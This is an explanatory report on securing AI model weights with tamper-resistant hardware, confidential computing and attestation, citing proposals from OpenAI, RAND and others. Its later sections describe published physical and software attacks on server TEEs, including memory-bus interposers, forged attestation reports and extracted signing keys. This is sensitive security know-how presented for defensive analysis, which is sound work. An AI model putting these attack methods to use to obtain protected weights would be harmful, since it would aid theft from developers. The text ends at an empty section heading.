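A battery adds cost and eventually runs out. Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) can protect a device while it has no power. A PUF derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody, not even the manufacturer, can control or copy. Many chips already derive a secret from the start-up state of their memory cells, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that this kind of PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

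An enclosure PUF derives the key from the casing's mesh instead. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, so the device can measure its own mesh when it starts and calculate a key from the result. The measurements vary slightly, so the device needs error correction to get the same key each time. It then uses this key to decrypt its stored data. When the power goes off, the key disappears and only ciphertext remains.

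If someone drills through the casing of an unplugged device, no sensor is active, but the drill changes the electrical properties of the mesh. The next time the device starts, it derives the wrong key from its measurements of the mesh, and the data stay unreadable. To recover the key, the attacker would have to restore the mesh's original properties or have measured them precisely before drilling.

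A running device needs more than this, because it has already calculated the key. According to Petrie and Aarne, deriving a key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the device should combine the PUF with active sensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe a single circuit that derives the key at start-up, then monitors the enclosure and deletes the key and any decrypted data if it detects tampering. This monitoring can run on external power, because the device loses the key anyway if the power fails. The conditions about data remanence still apply, since the running device holds the key and the decrypted data in ordinary volatile memory.

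The key is also exposed while the device is reading it. The measurements pass over internal wires and through small storage circuits, where a skilled enough attacker might observe them. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach these wires without first destroying the PUF. A PUF that can generate many different keys offers limited help, because a device that stores encrypted data must derive the same key again each time it reads that data.

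Error correction has to tolerate the slight changes that temperature and age cause in the mesh, or the device's owner will lose the data. But the more change it tolerates, the larger the hole an attacker could make without changing the key.

### False alarms, flat batteries and backups

A broken heater in a warehouse or a faulty power supply can push a sensor reading out of range just as an attacker can, and the module will erase its key in either case. Widening the permitted range reduces false alarms but lets attackers change the temperature or voltage further before the key is erased.

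The false alarm rate matters more as the number of modules grows. Suppose each module has a false alarm once in a hundred years on average. A bank with four modules would expect one every 25 years, while an operator with 10,000 would expect a hundred a year. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about tamper-responsive enclosures for AI chips, where even a low rate of false alerts could interrupt work across a large cluster. They give no measured rate for existing HSMs, so the long record of these devices in banking doesn't show whether the rate would be acceptable in an AI data centre.

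Batteries pose a similar problem, because one sealed inside the package is hard to tamper with but can't be replaced without opening the package. The owner can replace a battery outside the package, but a careless technician can erase the key by disconnecting the battery at the wrong moment. The protection also has to stay active while the device is shipped to the customer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering the device throughout the journey and compare this to the constant refrigeration that some goods already need.

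Zeroization also makes a module easy to sabotage, because anyone who can reach it can disable it by setting off its sensors. The design puts the secrecy of the key ahead of availability, which is usually the right choice for a bank that can switch to another HSM within seconds. Restoring the module itself takes longer. If it has erased the factory keys that prove its identity, its owner can't simply load new secrets and trust it again, and may have to replace it.

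The owner therefore needs a backup of anything it must not lose. It can keep the same master key in a second HSM at another site, or split the key into several parts, none of which reveals anything about the key on its own, and give each part to a different employee. Either backup must also be guarded. An attacker who persuades two employees to hand over their parts can get the key without drilling into the module and setting off its alarms.

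## The argument for protecting frozen weights the same way

In 2024, OpenAI and RAND each proposed keeping model weights in hardware that can use them but not release them, much as an HSM does with keys. Later proposals differ in what the hardware contains and how large its boundary is, but their reasoning is largely the same.

### The proposals

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for extending "trusted computing" from CPUs to AI accelerators. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity and could prove it was genuine. The developer would encrypt the weights for a particular GPU or group of GPUs, and the weights would stay encrypted until the GPU loaded them. Someone who broke into the host computer or storage system would find only ciphertext. OpenAI wanted to keep the weights from unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, as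 well as outside hackers.

OpenAI also explained why AI companies can't just copy the strictest existing practice for protecting private keys. Root certificate authorities, the organisations at the top of the system that vouches for websites' identities, can keep their keys permanently offline, split them among several people and post guards around the hardware. But weights are useful mainly online, because customers send requests at all hours and researchers need the weights to develop new models. Some hardware can protect online keys, but it supports only a limited range of operations.

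RAND used the same comparison more hopefully, as evidence that organisations can use a secret to provide a service at scale without anyone being able to read it. For SL4, it recommended confidential computing, which runs a workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's other software. RAND wanted the TEE to resist physical attacks, to generate the key for the weights and never release it, and to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. It noted that the GPU TEEs available in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks.

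For SL5, RAND proposed a new kind of HSM for machine learning. It would store the weights themselves, not just their key, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The device could run the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other options and expected every production deployment to use such devices, though it knew of no existing example. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which drew on an interview with Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav of the RAND team, reported that measures of this kind could take five years to deploy.

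People in online discussions of AI safety have suggested a similar device for model weights. It would load the weights into its own permanent memory and run inference, but have no command for reading the weights back. If it resisted physical attack well enough, a developer could even run a closed model on a customer's premises.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed version, the secure weight module (SWM), in *AI Security Priorities*. The more than 20 leaders and experts they consulted from industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among possible AI security projects. An SWM would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, only fixed hardware that accepts a few commands. A TEE on an ordinary processor depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. The drawback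 is that an SWM needs what amounts to a full GPU, whereas an existing HSM contains fairly simple cryptographic circuits. Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies the idea to a whole building, with fixed software, limited outside connections and restricted physical access. According to RAND, developers could build such a facility today with proven technology. But a technician working there is already inside the outer boundary, so the facility has to rely on supervision and internal partitions to protect the weights from staff.

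### Five premises

The full argument for carrying the cryptoprocessor pattern over to weights has five premises:

1. Every stored copy of the weights is useless without a key.
2. The key goes only to genuine hardware in a known state.
3. Decrypted weights exist only inside the boundary.
4. The device detects any attempt to open the boundary and erases its secrets before anyone can read them.
5. No permitted operation, and no person with authority over the device, can bring the weights out.

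If all five are true, a person with physical access can stop the service but cannot take the weights.

Each premise addresses a different way to obtain readable weights. A thief could copy a stored file (premise 1), connect a fake or altered accelerator to obtain the key (premise 2), probe the wiring outside the boundary (premise 3), cut the device open (premise 4), or use its normal commands or an employee who controls it (premise 5). The thief needs only one of these methods to work, as the Cambridge attack on the IBM 4758's command interface showed.

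OpenAI's proposed measures for accelerators mainly concern the first three premises, although OpenAI also suggested research into systems that wipe a data centre's contents after unauthorised access. RAND's HSM and the SWM are meant to satisfy all five.

Premises 2 to 5 each face a difficulty. Attestation can support premise 2, but only if the hardware's signing keys stay secret. Premise 3 is hard to satisfy on current accelerators because they keep weights in separate memory chips. Premise 4 requires a sealed enclosure around hardware far larger and hotter than a bank's HSM. Premise 5 covers people who already have permission to move the weights. The conclusion also applies only to the weights. Gekker and colleagues note that an attacker could use a model's outputs to train an imitation of it, a technique called distillation, without obtaining the original.

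### Is every stored copy encrypted?

Encrypting a file of weights is easy, and RAND asks for 256-bit encryption at SL2, with the keys in a dedicated management system. Doing this consistently would remove some of the risks from insiders without any new hardware. For example, a repair worker who found an unwiped drive or someone who stole a backup tape would have only ciphertext.

Keeping every copy inside sealed hardware is much harder for weights than for cryptographic keys. A cryptoprocessor can generate a key inside its own package, but weights come from a training cluster, where they exist long before anyone could load them into a sealed module.

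During training, the system regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin the whole run. A 90-day run that saved a checkpoint every six hours would produce 360 of them, and the last few would be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model. Gekker and colleagues observe that current work on confidential computing mainly addresses inference, even though training systems handle equally sensitive material.

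Researchers also need copies of the weights. According to RAND, many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give the user full access to the weights. At SL2, RAND accepts several untracked copies on a company's internal network if the company either prevents copies that break its security rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, employees can no longer make their own copies. The weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, which may include separate copies for training, research and production. At most 20 people can make another copy, and each new one needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

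Practice has lagged behind these recommendations. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though she expected companies to move them into data centres. They may have done so since, but outsiders cannot easily check.

A single unprotected copy of the weights can defeat the protection on all the others. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate route of attack and warns that thieves could use one to get around otherwise comprehensive security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running models inside TEEs, gives the same warning about insecure backups. A technician who can't get into a sealed accelerator may look for the same weights on a research server.

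If a device generates the key for the weights and never releases it, as RAND recommends for SL4, erasing that key also makes any backups encrypted under it unreadable. The developer would need either another copy of the weights encrypted for a second device or a spare key. RAND rules out spare keys at SL5, where losing the key to some data means losing the data for good. A developer could accept this rule only if it had several copies of the weights encrypted under independent keys.

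Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate its weights from the beginning of training, so that even the owner can't read them directly. RAND describes training on a completely isolated network and loading the finished weights there into the HSM, the only storage device allowed to leave. Both approaches would make everyday research harder, since researchers could no longer copy the weights to any machine they wanted.

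Premise 1 is therefore easiest to satisfy when a customer hosts the model. The developer can send the customer only ciphertext, and the customer's staff have no access to the developer's research servers. Inside the developer's company, the premise depends on every team that handles the weights, and at least some companies did not meet it in 2025.

### What freezing the weights changes

Frozen weights never have to leave an inference device, so its hardware can enforce a one-way path. Gekker and colleagues propose dividing the chip's memory into a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways would connect the two without letting weights pass into the second area. The device also has to zeroize itself when someone attacks it, so it would still need a way to make the write-once store unreadable.

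Frozen weights are also easy to check for tampering. A device can reduce a terabyte of weights to a 32-byte hash and compare it with the hash of the approved version. If an attacker had altered the weights, the hashes would differ. RAND recommends frequent checks of this kind for security software, against a protected reference copy that it calls a "gold image". The same method works for any file that shouldn't change.

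The check also solves most of the freshness problem. An attacker could still try loading an older model the developer once approved, so the device must track which hash is current. The KV cache changes constantly, so it needs the full set of protections.

The third advantage is that the owner can reload frozen weights after an erasure. Loading a terabyte takes only minutes, though checking or replacing the device first could take much longer. A false alarm therefore interrupts the service without destroying the model, so a developer can use more sensitive alarms than it could if the device held the only copy.

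Fine-tuning removes some of these advantages. RAND's proposed HSM supports it, so the weights inside could change and no longer match the original hash. An erasure would also destroy the new version if no other copy existed. The accelerator that Gekker and colleagues describe only performs inference, so it avoids both problems.

Freezing the weights also helps an eavesdropper, because the accelerator keeps rereading the same numbers. Someone who can observe plaintext traffic but misses part of it can wait for the next pass. Encrypting the weights under a new key doesn't prevent this, because the plaintext stays the same.

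### A terabyte compared with 32 bytes

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte, about 31 billion times the size of a 32-byte key.

The amount of data the device has to read differs just as much. An HSM needs only one or a few keys for each operation, whereas inference constantly needs the weights in bulk. If a model used every parameter for every token and produced 20 tokens a second, its compute cores would have to read 20 terabytes a second.

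Real systems reduce this in two ways. They process many users' requests together, so one pass through the weights produces a token for each user. Many large models also have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If our trillion-parameter model used 5 percent of them, it would read 50 gigabytes per token for a single user, or one terabyte a second at the same speed. This is still equivalent to 31 billion keys every second. Unlike the 4758's boundary, one that protects the weights must either enclose enough fast memory for the whole model or contain decryption circuits that can keep up with memory outside it.

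A partial leak of a key also differs in value from a partial leak of weights. An attacker who learns half of a 256-bit key still faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities, too many to try. A partial key is therefore almost useless until only a few dozen bits are missing, when it becomes as useful as the whole key.

The value of stolen weights probably rises more gradually with the amount stolen. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per parameter, so a thief could leave behind half of each byte. It also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities, partly because of mixture-of-experts designs, though it is unclear whether 1 percent would be useful at all. These are judgements in a young field, and RAND advises developers to assume that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of their actual size.

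Even so, size gives weights a form of protection that keys can't have. A developer can limit how much data leaves a server. RAND's example, for a server where researchers run their own code on the weights, is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, our trillion-parameter model would take centuries to leave:

| What leaves the server | Size | Time at 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 285 years |
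| All the weights, four bits each | 500 gigabytes | 143 years |
| A quarter of the weights, four bits each | 125 gigabytes | 36 years |
| 1 percent of the weights, one byte each | 10 gigabytes | 2.9 years |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 0.3 seconds |

The last row shows a weakness in relying on premise 1. If a company encrypts its weights and treats the ciphertext as safe to store anywhere, a thief who has copied the ciphertext needs only the key. The key is 32 bytes, too small for any practical limit on outgoing data to stop. The company still has to restrict access to the encrypted files, or protect the key much better than it would need to protect the weights.

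RAND's HSM avoids this problem by keeping the weights only inside protected devices, so ordinary storage holds no ciphertext to steal. But a device that has erased its weights has to get them back from another protected device, which needs some way to send them out. RAND left open whether these devices should be able to copy weights to one another, and how.

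## What confidential computing on GPUs protects, and what it leaves out

Before a model can run, a machine must receive the key to its encrypted weights. Under premise 2, that machine must be genuine and in a known state. The main technology for checking this is confidential computing, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer in their clouds and NVIDIA has built into its recent data-centre GPUs. Its designers meant it to defend against an attacker who controls a server's software, so it protects weights much better from a remote administrator than from a technician who has opened the server.

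### How a TEE differs from a cryptoprocessor

Confidential computing runs a workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the operating system can't read a TEE's memory, and administrators can't use their normal tools to inspect a program running inside it. Like the IBM 4758, the hardware can also attest to the software it is running.

Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can start or stop a confidential virtual machine but shouldn't be able to read its memory.

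Like Best's chip, a processor with a TEE encrypts data before writing it to external memory. But the server around it has no mesh, and usually no circuit that erases the keys when someone opens the case. A technician can attach equipment to the memory sockets, and the processor will keep decrypting data. A TEE also runs large amounts of ordinary software on a general-purpose processor, often one shared with other customers, whereas an HSM accepts a few commands on dedicated hardware.

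Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's software, the network and the storage. They quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that aims to ensure that reading a TEE's contents is not "an economically or logically viable attack". A TEE can meet this standard even if an attack is possible, as long as the attack costs too much to be worthwhile.

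### Loading an encrypted model

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a company can run a developer's model on its own servers without being able to read the weights. Combined with the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service. The ciphertext can then sit in ordinary storage.
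2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine with a GPU attached. The hardware measures the software as it loads, meaning that it computes hashes of it.
3. The virtual machine generates a new key pair and asks the key service for the weights' key. It sends signed reports from the CPU and the GPU as evidence, together with its new public key.
4. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It can pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA's own attestation service.
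5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine has the private key needed to decrypt it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them across. The GPU decrypts them and runs the model.

The CPU includes the virtual machine's public key in the report it signs. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a genuine report, attach a different public key and receive the key that decrypts the weights.

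In this version the weights exist in plaintext in two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the CPU just passes on ciphertext. If an accelerator has no TEE of its own, the designer can treat it as an extension of the CPU's TEE, but the weights then travel to it unencrypted.

Intel (2026) documents a service that checks the CPU and GPU together for NVIDIA's H100 and the newer Blackwell-generation B200. *Attestable Audit* (2026) also lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, among the GPUs with TEE support. The paper describes a server that hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in its attestation, so an outsider can check which model is running without seeing the weights.

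The key service needs as much protection as the weights. Using the cloud provider's service is most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider could then technically decrypt the weights, which the arrangement was supposed to prevent. A developer can instead run the service on its own machines, if it can build one securely and check attestations correctly. The third option, which RAND's top two security levels effectively require, is to run the service inside the TEE, but some TEEs have no permanent storage to keep a key between restarts.

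The list of approved software also needs maintenance. If a developer finds a flaw in the program that loads the weights but leaves the old version on the list, an attacker can run that version, pass the check and exploit the flaw. A measurement only identifies a program, so someone still has to audit its source code and confirm that the approved program was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that gives identical results every time, so that each party can build the program independently and compare the results.

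### What NVIDIA's threat model covers

NVIDIA treats the operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted. It says a host's administrators can't expose a protected workload by inspecting memory, searching disks or using debugging tools. It also lists risks the design doesn't cover, such as flaws in the application, an operator who shuts the workload down, and insecure networks or storage.

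Physical attacks appear in neither list, so a reader could assume that "untrusted" infrastructure includes the people who can open the server. Thiergart and colleagues state that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, citing NVIDIA's white paper on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Their draft does not assess the later Rubin generation. TEE support alone wouldn't show that a Rubin GPU resists probing, since Hopper and Blackwell also have it.

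Outsiders have had trouble checking the details. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes parts of the system as sparsely documented in NVIDIA's official material, so it reconstructs the architecture by auditing NVIDIA's software and observing it as it runs.

Chipmakers sell physical protection for some AI hardware. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of a chip family for AI outside data centres. TechPowerUp published the press release as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. AMD says these chips protect critical information against sophisticated physical attacks, a promise it doesn't make for SEV-SNP on its servers.

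### Blackwell's dependence on the CPU

Thiergart and colleagues found that two of Blackwell's protections, keeping outsiders away from the GPU's memory and verifying the code that runs there, depend on a TEE in the CPU. Someone who defeats the CPU's TEE can therefore undermine the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU.

Their draft standard for SL5 calls for an accelerator that protects itself even if the host is entirely hostile. It would have an identity key from the factory, and a separate secure component would store its other keys out of the host's reach. The accelerator would control which parts of its memory the host could access, and the host couldn't override this. It would withdraw the host's access before decrypting incoming data and restore it only after encrypting the results. It would accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer. Before trusting a delivery, the buyer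 would test a sample of accelerators to confirm that these features worked.

The draft also requires encryption on the links between accelerators and tamper protection wherever data exist in plaintext, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory. It leaves the choice of mechanism open and mentions zeroization only as a possible response to tampering.

An accelerator that runs only signed code could still leak weights. A model runs as a long sequence of small programs, and a hostile host might call signed programs in an unusual order that copies the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism against it.

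They consider two approaches promising. With Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the model's owner doesn't have to trust the CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. The other approach combines many small operations into a few large programs, which the developer can verify individually and together. This doesn't need the chipmaker's help but may make the software harder to write.

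Ascend-CC addresses the dependence on the CPU that Thiergart and colleagues found in Blackwell. It removes the CPU from the trusted components, so a broken CPU TEE would no longer expose the accelerator. Someone could still probe the accelerator itself, which is why the draft lists tamper protection as a separate requirement. The draft also warns that such hardware takes years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for it while chips are still at the architecture stage.

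### Attacks through the memory sockets

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four physical attacks on the CPU TEEs that cloud providers use. Each relies on an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. All four target the CPU's plug-in memory, not the memory on the GPU.

Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) attributes WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM to KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It puts the cost of their interposers at $50 to $1,000. The third, TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), became public in October 2025 and extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published the most recent attack in September 2026,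 in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Products | Memory | Published cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Protected data with few possible values |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to alter or replay it |
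| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory in plaintext and forged attestation reports |

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks in which the interposer only records ciphertext. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to their plaintexts. This works for data with few possible values, such as the intermediate steps of some signing calculations. A block of model weights probably has far too many possible values for such a dictionary, so the main danger to the weights is the theft of short keys.

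Battering RAM and DDRop are active attacks. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM interposer behaves normally until the attacker switches it on, then redirects the processor's memory requests to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven describes Battering RAM as a successor to BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same team. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed.

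DDR5 blocks the redirection trick, so DDRop instead drops selected writes to memory, which makes the processor read old data as if it were current. The researchers used it to switch a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode, copy its memory in plaintext and then restore everything, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that copying memory this way worked only in TDX's default mode. The researchers could forge attestation reports even in the stronger optional mode.

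An earlier study put the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. The new prices all fit within the $1,000 budget of OC1, the weakest attacker in RAND's scale, although an OC1 attacker would lack the necessary skill. The prices also leave out labour, and DDRop's $159 excludes research, development and assembly. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs and firmware, so later attackers won't have to repeat all of that work. Reading a TEE's memory is now affordable for anyone with the skills and access, which is a problem for the Consortium's standard.

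### What a stolen attestation key does to the GPU's evidence

TEE.fail bears most directly on premise 2. An Intel server uses a key certified by Intel to prove that it is genuine. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from servers with fully trusted, up-to-date status, then used it to sign false reports. These reports could let a computer with no TEE protection pass as a genuine TDX machine.

The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing uses confidential virtual machines as its trust anchor, so breaking the CPU's attestation also breaks the GPU's. They presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to extract a key from the GPU. The borrowed attestation let them run two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, outside any TEE while still passing NVIDIA's check.

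In the loading process above, a key service that accepted this evidence would send the weights' key to a computer whose owner could read that key, although the study did not involve stealing model weights. The extracted Intel key can also sign reports for software on other computers, so guarding the servers that run the model is not enough. The key service also has to reject processors that an attacker may have had access to, even if their evidence passes every check.

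Attackers can exploit another weakness without a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert a connection so that the client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The attack is possible because attestation identifies the software but not where the server is.

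### Why server memory lost its protection against replay

Dictionary attacks are possible on current server TEEs because they use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted these attacks. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, its encryption changed with every write, so storing the same data twice at the same address gave two different ciphertexts.

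When Intel moved SGX from PCs to servers, it dropped protections for integrity and freshness. In return, the amount of memory SGX could encrypt rose from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, according to Chuang and colleagues.

The size of a hash tree shows why designers made this trade. With 64-byte blocks, 512 megabytes contain about 8 million blocks and one terabyte contains about 17 billion, so a binary tree would grow from 23 levels to 34. The processor could keep a much smaller share of the larger tree on the chip, so it would have to fetch more of it from memory during ordinary work. Encryption that changes with every write also needs a counter for each block, and at eight bytes each, the counters would take up an eighth of the memory. Real designs are more efficient, but the overhead still grows with the memory they protect.

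TDX's optional mode adds cryptographic integrity checks but still doesn't guarantee freshness. It stops an attacker from tampering with data encrypted under someone else's key, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge the attestation of a virtual machine they had started themselves.

Frozen weights have little need for freshness, the guarantee that a memory read returns the most recently written data. The processor's own records need it because they change while the machine runs. These records include the tables that control which virtual machine can access which memory. DDRop attacked these tables, and such an attack can give an attacker access to the weights even though the weights never change.

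### How Intel and AMD replied

AMD and Intel both consider these attacks outside what their products are designed to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, rules out any mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not fixing another attack that required access to the motherboard, reported by researchers from KU Leuven and other universities. Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that "these types of physical attacks" were out of scope, and listed its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

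Both companies are open about the limits of what they promise, which is reasonable. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. An AI company that buys these servers therefore needs its own protection against people who can open them.

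### The case for using it anyway

Confidential computing is meant to stop a cloud operator's administrators from reading a server's memory remotely. It also protects the weights from a remote attacker who has taken over the host, which happens far more often than motherboard tampering. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, well above most hardware proposals.

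The physical attacks also require both access to the hardware and control of the server's software. For DDRop, an attacker must install the interposer and control the hypervisor and the server's start-up software. Chuang and colleagues tapped the memory and modified the operating system. A hardware technician usually doesn't have an administrator's password, and an administrator working remotely can't reach the sockets. If an operator keeps these jobs separate, an attacker has to recruit two people, or recruit one and use malicious software.

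*TEE Anchor* argues that tight physical security in data centres also helps machines resist these attacks, because the attacker has to install the interposer directly on the machine. It proposes that an organisation vouch for its own TEEs as an additional check. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of TEE services, mostly in the cryptocurrency industry, have begun to verify that a server is in a secure cloud facility. A stricter approach is to accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. A key extracted from any other processor would then be useless for obtaining the weights.

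Providers can also remove the administrator's access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Nitro, a system Amazon designed so that its own operators cannot access it. Amazon guarantees this in its terms of service, and an outside firm has reviewed the design.

All of these measures require trusting the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, contractors, tampering during delivery and government compulsion as ways to get an interposer into a server. They say installing theirs takes minutes, about as long as replacing a faulty memory module. After that, the attack runs entirely in software, so the technician doesn't have to come back. The locks and the separation of jobs don't protect the developer from a customer that hosts the model on its own premises, because the customer controls both.

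Protection against the host's administrators is also less solid than the design suggests, at least on AMD processors. Three recent attacks need no physical access:

- *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines or forge their attestation reports.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the extraction, from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, of the secret seed behind their attestation keys.
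- *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can recover data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

AMD's security promise for SEV-SNP covers software attacks, and AMD gave SKYFALL an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. A vendor can often fix such flaws with an update or in its next chip, but it has no plans to fix those it considers out of scope. Still, a developer that relies on a TEE to keep administrators out should expect periods when a determined one could get in.

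### How far weight-custody standards have got

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for applying this kind of key release to model weights. A developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving hardware proves that it meets those conditions. The standard is intended for AI companies whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports what OPAQUE says it has tested and what the public can check.

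OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The H100 is a Hopper GPU, so this test doesn't cover Blackwell or Rubin. This is also the company's account of its own product, which it has released only as a developer preview.

The public version proves less. Its demonstration runs the key service and the protected workload together in one ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the protocol's logic works as written, but a developer still has to test the protocol on a particular server to know whether it works there.

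WCM lets a developer withdraw access if the conditions change. This can stop the next release of the key, but it can't recall a key or weights that someone has already copied. A verifier also can't tell from a valid signature whether it came from a genuine processor or from an attacker who had extracted the processor's key. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers to the published research on physical attacks.

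## How GPU memory and interconnects break the analogy

Under premise 3, decrypted weights exist only inside the security boundary. IBM's 4758 met this condition for its own secrets by sealing a small computer, including its main memory, in one package. An AI accelerator holds far more plaintext, in separate memory chips beside the processor, and a large model needs several accelerators. The designer has to draw the boundary around the processor, the package or the whole rack, and protect all the wiring that crosses it.

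### Why the weights sit outside the processor

NVIDIA's H100 has a 50-megabyte cache on the same silicon as its cores, and smaller memories beside each core bring the total to a little over 100 megabytes. The same package contains 80 gigabytes of HBM, 1,600 times as much as the cache. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would fill the HBM of 13 H100s, or the caches of 20,000. The newer Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so four could hold the same model with some room left for the KV cache.

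The cores reread the weights constantly, so the memory has to be fast as well as large. The table compares HBM with NVLink, the connection between GPUs, using VentureBeat's figures for Blackwell and Rubin.

| GPU | HBM bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | About 3 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | About 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rubin | About 22 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |

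An operator can't keep the weights in a better-protected part of the server and send them to the GPU whenever it needs them, because the transfer would be too slow. The weights have to stay in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for as long as the model is running. A Rubin GPU reads its HBM at 22 terabytes a second, fast enough to read all of it 76 times every second. An H100 takes about 27 milliseconds to read 80 gigabytes of weights from HBM. Fetching them over its PCIe connection to the CPU, which carries 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, would take at least 1.25 seconds.

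### Locked but not encrypted

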